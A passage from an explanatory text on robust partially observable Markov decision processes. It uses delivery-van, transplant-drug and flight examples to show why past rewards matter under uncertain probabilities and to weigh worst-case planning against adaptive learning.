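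This no longer works when the probabilities are uncertain. The decision maker has a set of possible beliefs, one for each choice the adversary may have made. Rasouli and Saghafian (2018), in *Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, show that even this set isn't enough to choose the best action.

Suppose a delivery van may have hidden engine damage, and the probability of damage could be anything from 0 to 1. Its morning trip earns 10 if the engine is sound and 0 if it is damaged, but the firm doesn't see the earnings until evening. In the afternoon the firm can send the van for repair, which is worth 6 if the engine is damaged and 2 if it is sound, or make a short trip worth 4 either way.

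| Afternoon choice | Afternoon only: sound, damaged | Worst | Whole day: sound, damaged | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 2, 6 | 2 | 12, 6 | 6 |
| Short trip | 4, 4 | 4 | 14, 4 | 4 |

A firm that considers only the afternoon makes the short trip. If it wants the best guarantee for the whole day, it should repair the van, because the morning went badly in the case where the van is damaged. With a single known probability of damage, the expected morning earnings would add the same amount to both choices, and the firm could ignore them. In a robust problem, the worst-case probability can differ between choices, so past rewards have to stay in the calculation. Rasouli and Saghafian therefore store, alongside each possible belief, the lowest expected reward the process could have earned in reaching it.

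The best policy may have to randomise unless the adversary can see the actions. Suilen and colleagues report that, even for sa-rectangular sets, it can matter whether the adversary fixes the transition model once or changes it over time. Papers that leave this assumption unstated may address different problems.

Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, examine how much harder the hidden state makes the problem. They study sa-rectangular sets in which a finite list of corner points defines each row's possibilities. They ask, among other things, whether some policy can guarantee reaching a target with at least a given probability. If both sides see the state, every correct answer, whether yes or no, has a short proof. If the agent can't see it, the question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer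 it correctly in every case. The question is already undecidable for ordinary POMDPs with infinite horizons, so the difficulty comes mainly from the hidden state, not the uncertainty set.

Practical methods have to approximate. Suilen and colleagues list convex optimisation, robust value iteration (repeated updates with a robust Bellman equation), and recurrent neural networks, which keep a running summary of past observations.

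Drugs that prevent rejection after an organ transplant can also cause diabetes, and tests for both conditions can be wrong. In 2017 Alireza Boloori, Soroush Saghafian and coauthors applied an ambiguous POMDP to the choice of drugs. Saghafian's model gives weight to both the worst and the best case, rather than the worst alone, so the policy can reflect a doctor's attitude to ambiguity. The researchers used clinical data to compare the policy with current practice, and reported that it increased patients' quality-adjusted life expectancy and lowered costs, but they did not treat patients with it.

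### Adaptation and worst-case planning

Critics of worst-case planning argue that a system should find out which transition model it faces instead of guarding against all of them. Suppose the blockage probability on the delivery firm's fast route is fixed at either 0.02 or 0.36. The fast route is then worth 9.8 or 6.4 per trip, respectively, while the safe route is worth 8. Over 1,000 trips, a planner who commits to the route with the best worst case chooses the safe one and earns 8,000.

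A firm that tries the fast route 50 times first would expect 1 blockage if the road is good and 18 if it is bad, so it would almost always learn which is true. If the road is bad, the trial costs about 80 in total, or 1% of the earnings. If it is good, the firm earns about 9,800.

The flight results also support this argument. Changing course after weather updates reduced the delay from 51.5% to 25.1% or more under uncertain probabilities. Robustness gave a smaller further reduction of almost 10 points. In the reduced problem, even a planner who assumes a storm is certain to form benefits from turning back towards the direct route when it doesn't.

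Better data can also make caution unnecessary. The delivery firm's robust choice changed from the safe route to the fast one when its records grew from 20 trips to 100. Recording 80 more trips may cost the firm less than avoiding the fast route for years.

Defenders of worst-case planning reply that some failures happen before there is time to adapt. If a blockage destroyed the firm's only van, the 50-trip trial would end early 64% of the time even on the good road. In cancer screening, the effect of a poor strategy may take decades to appear. The storm alarm described above needs five hours of observations, but the flight lasts 45 minutes.

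The timing of information matters as much as its amount. Suilen and colleagues describe a drone flying in uncertain weather. If the crew can observe the conditions first, it can compute a policy for them; otherwise, it needs one policy that works in all possible conditions.

A planner can often start with a robust policy, collect data where mistakes do little harm, and shrink the set of plausible transition models as evidence accumulates. A firm with one van, for example, could use traffic reports to record blockages on a fast route before sending the van that way. It would still need to allow for future changes in traffic.
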